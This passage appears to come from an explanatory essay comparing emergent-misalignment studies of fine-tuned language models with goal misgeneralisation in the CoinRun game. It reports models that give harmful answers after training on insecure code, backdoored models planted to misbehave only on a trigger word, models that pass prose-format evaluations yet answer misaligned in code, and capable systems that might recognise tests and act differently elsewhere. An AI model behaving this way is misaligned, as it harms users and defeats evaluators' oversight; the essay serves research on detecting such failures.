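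One control experiment closely resembles moving the coin. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it, for instance for teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned. In the original data, each answer fits both "write insecure code" and "harm a user who trusts you". The explicit request rules out the second reading. The researchers conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Models trained on secure code, or trained to comply with harmful requests, did not show the same broad misalignment either.

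### Why the change spreads

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why models learn a broad lesson when the training data also fit a narrow one, by comparing the two solutions inside the network. A model can learn the narrow solution, but the researchers had to add a loss term based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to achieve this. The broad solution, general misalignment, achieves a lower loss, is more robust to disturbances and has more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining.

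This is close to simplicity bias in the games, but Soligo and colleagues measure properties of both solutions directly, so "easier" has some independent meaning.

The broad lesson still has limits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and datasets with 822 prompts from real conversations. They measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the activations of the original model, before any harmful training. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

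The true relation is probably looser for single prompts. Li and colleagues report the network layer with the best correlation in each setting, and they averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts. They also kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. But the pattern appeared in many layers, and it means someone could roughly forecast, before fine-tuning, where the misbehaviour would occur.

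In their next experiment, which bears directly on concept extrapolation, they rewrote datasets in another format without changing the content. For example, one dataset trains a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same recorder solos. Across models and datasets, the change of format reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, so the models did not extend what they had learned by meaning alone.

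*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports another case in which an unintended feature affected the result, as the opponent's paddle did in Pong. A few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the models' misalignment almost at once, largely because of differences in response length. With lengths equalised and the content preserved, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### How far the comparison with CoinRun goes

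Both sets of experiments use narrow training data that are consistent with more than one generalisation. In both, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and features that people consider irrelevant can affect the result. The language-model results therefore make it harder to dismiss goal misgeneralisation as a peculiarity of small networks and crude graphics. Greater capability also does not seem to protect against unwanted generalisation, since the rate was higher in GPT-4.1, although these models differ in more than capability.

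But Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent competently pursues one thing, whereas the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers of many unrelated kinds, and most of the time its answers aren't harmful. Nobody has identified a goal that the harmful answers serve. One popular explanation is that the model takes on an evil persona, which would give these answers a common source. Li and colleagues dispute this. When they made models evil by instruction instead of training, the harm did not depend on distance from any training data. They also found that the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misalignment varied with the dataset. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated,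 at −0.04.

The two cases also need opposite corrections. CoinRun's reward is right, and its designers want the agent to pursue the same goal in new levels. The answers in the insecure-code dataset are wrong, and a developer who needs such data, perhaps to test security tools, wants the model to apply what it learns only to similar coding tasks. A good extrapolation method would have to extend goals to new situations and also limit how far a lesson generalizes, and the games test only whether it can extend goals.

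Finally, GPT-4o had learned a great deal before fine-tuning, including what malicious people say, while the CoinRun agent learned its goal from scratch. Fine-tuning may therefore make existing behaviour more likely instead of teaching a new goal. The maze agents are a closer parallel than CoinRun because they trained on two goals in succession and stayed attracted to the first, but they had not already learned a concept of harm.

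### What good behaviour in tests can show

An agent that collects the coin in every test level could still have a goal that differs from the intended one outside the test. As in the argument from identical rewards, if two goals call for the same behaviour in every test, passing the tests does not change their relative odds.

Betley and colleagues constructed such a case by fine-tuning models, which then misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. If the trigger appears in one message in 100,000, a test with 1,000 random messages has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300,000 messages.

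The researchers planted that trigger, but they also found that an answer format can have a similar effect without anyone planting it. Some models fine-tuned on insecure code seemed unaffected when they answered the eight questions in ordinary prose, so an evaluator who used only that format would have passed them. The same models gave misaligned answers when they were asked to write them as Python code.

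Tests can still rule out any goal that would have produced different behaviour. An agent that turns back for a coin it has passed does not have the goal of always moving right. For agents like those in CoinRun, these tests justify a fair amount of confidence, because a small network trained only on platform levels cannot represent that someone is testing it. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere, in which case more such tests would add little confidence.

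Armstrong told Filan that anyone who used these methods on a very powerful AI would have to base that decision on a theoretical framework they considered solid, developed with the help of experiments on images and other simple cases. By that standard, a success rate in CoinRun matters less than an explanation of why the agent generalised as it did, and Aligned AI has not published such an explanation.
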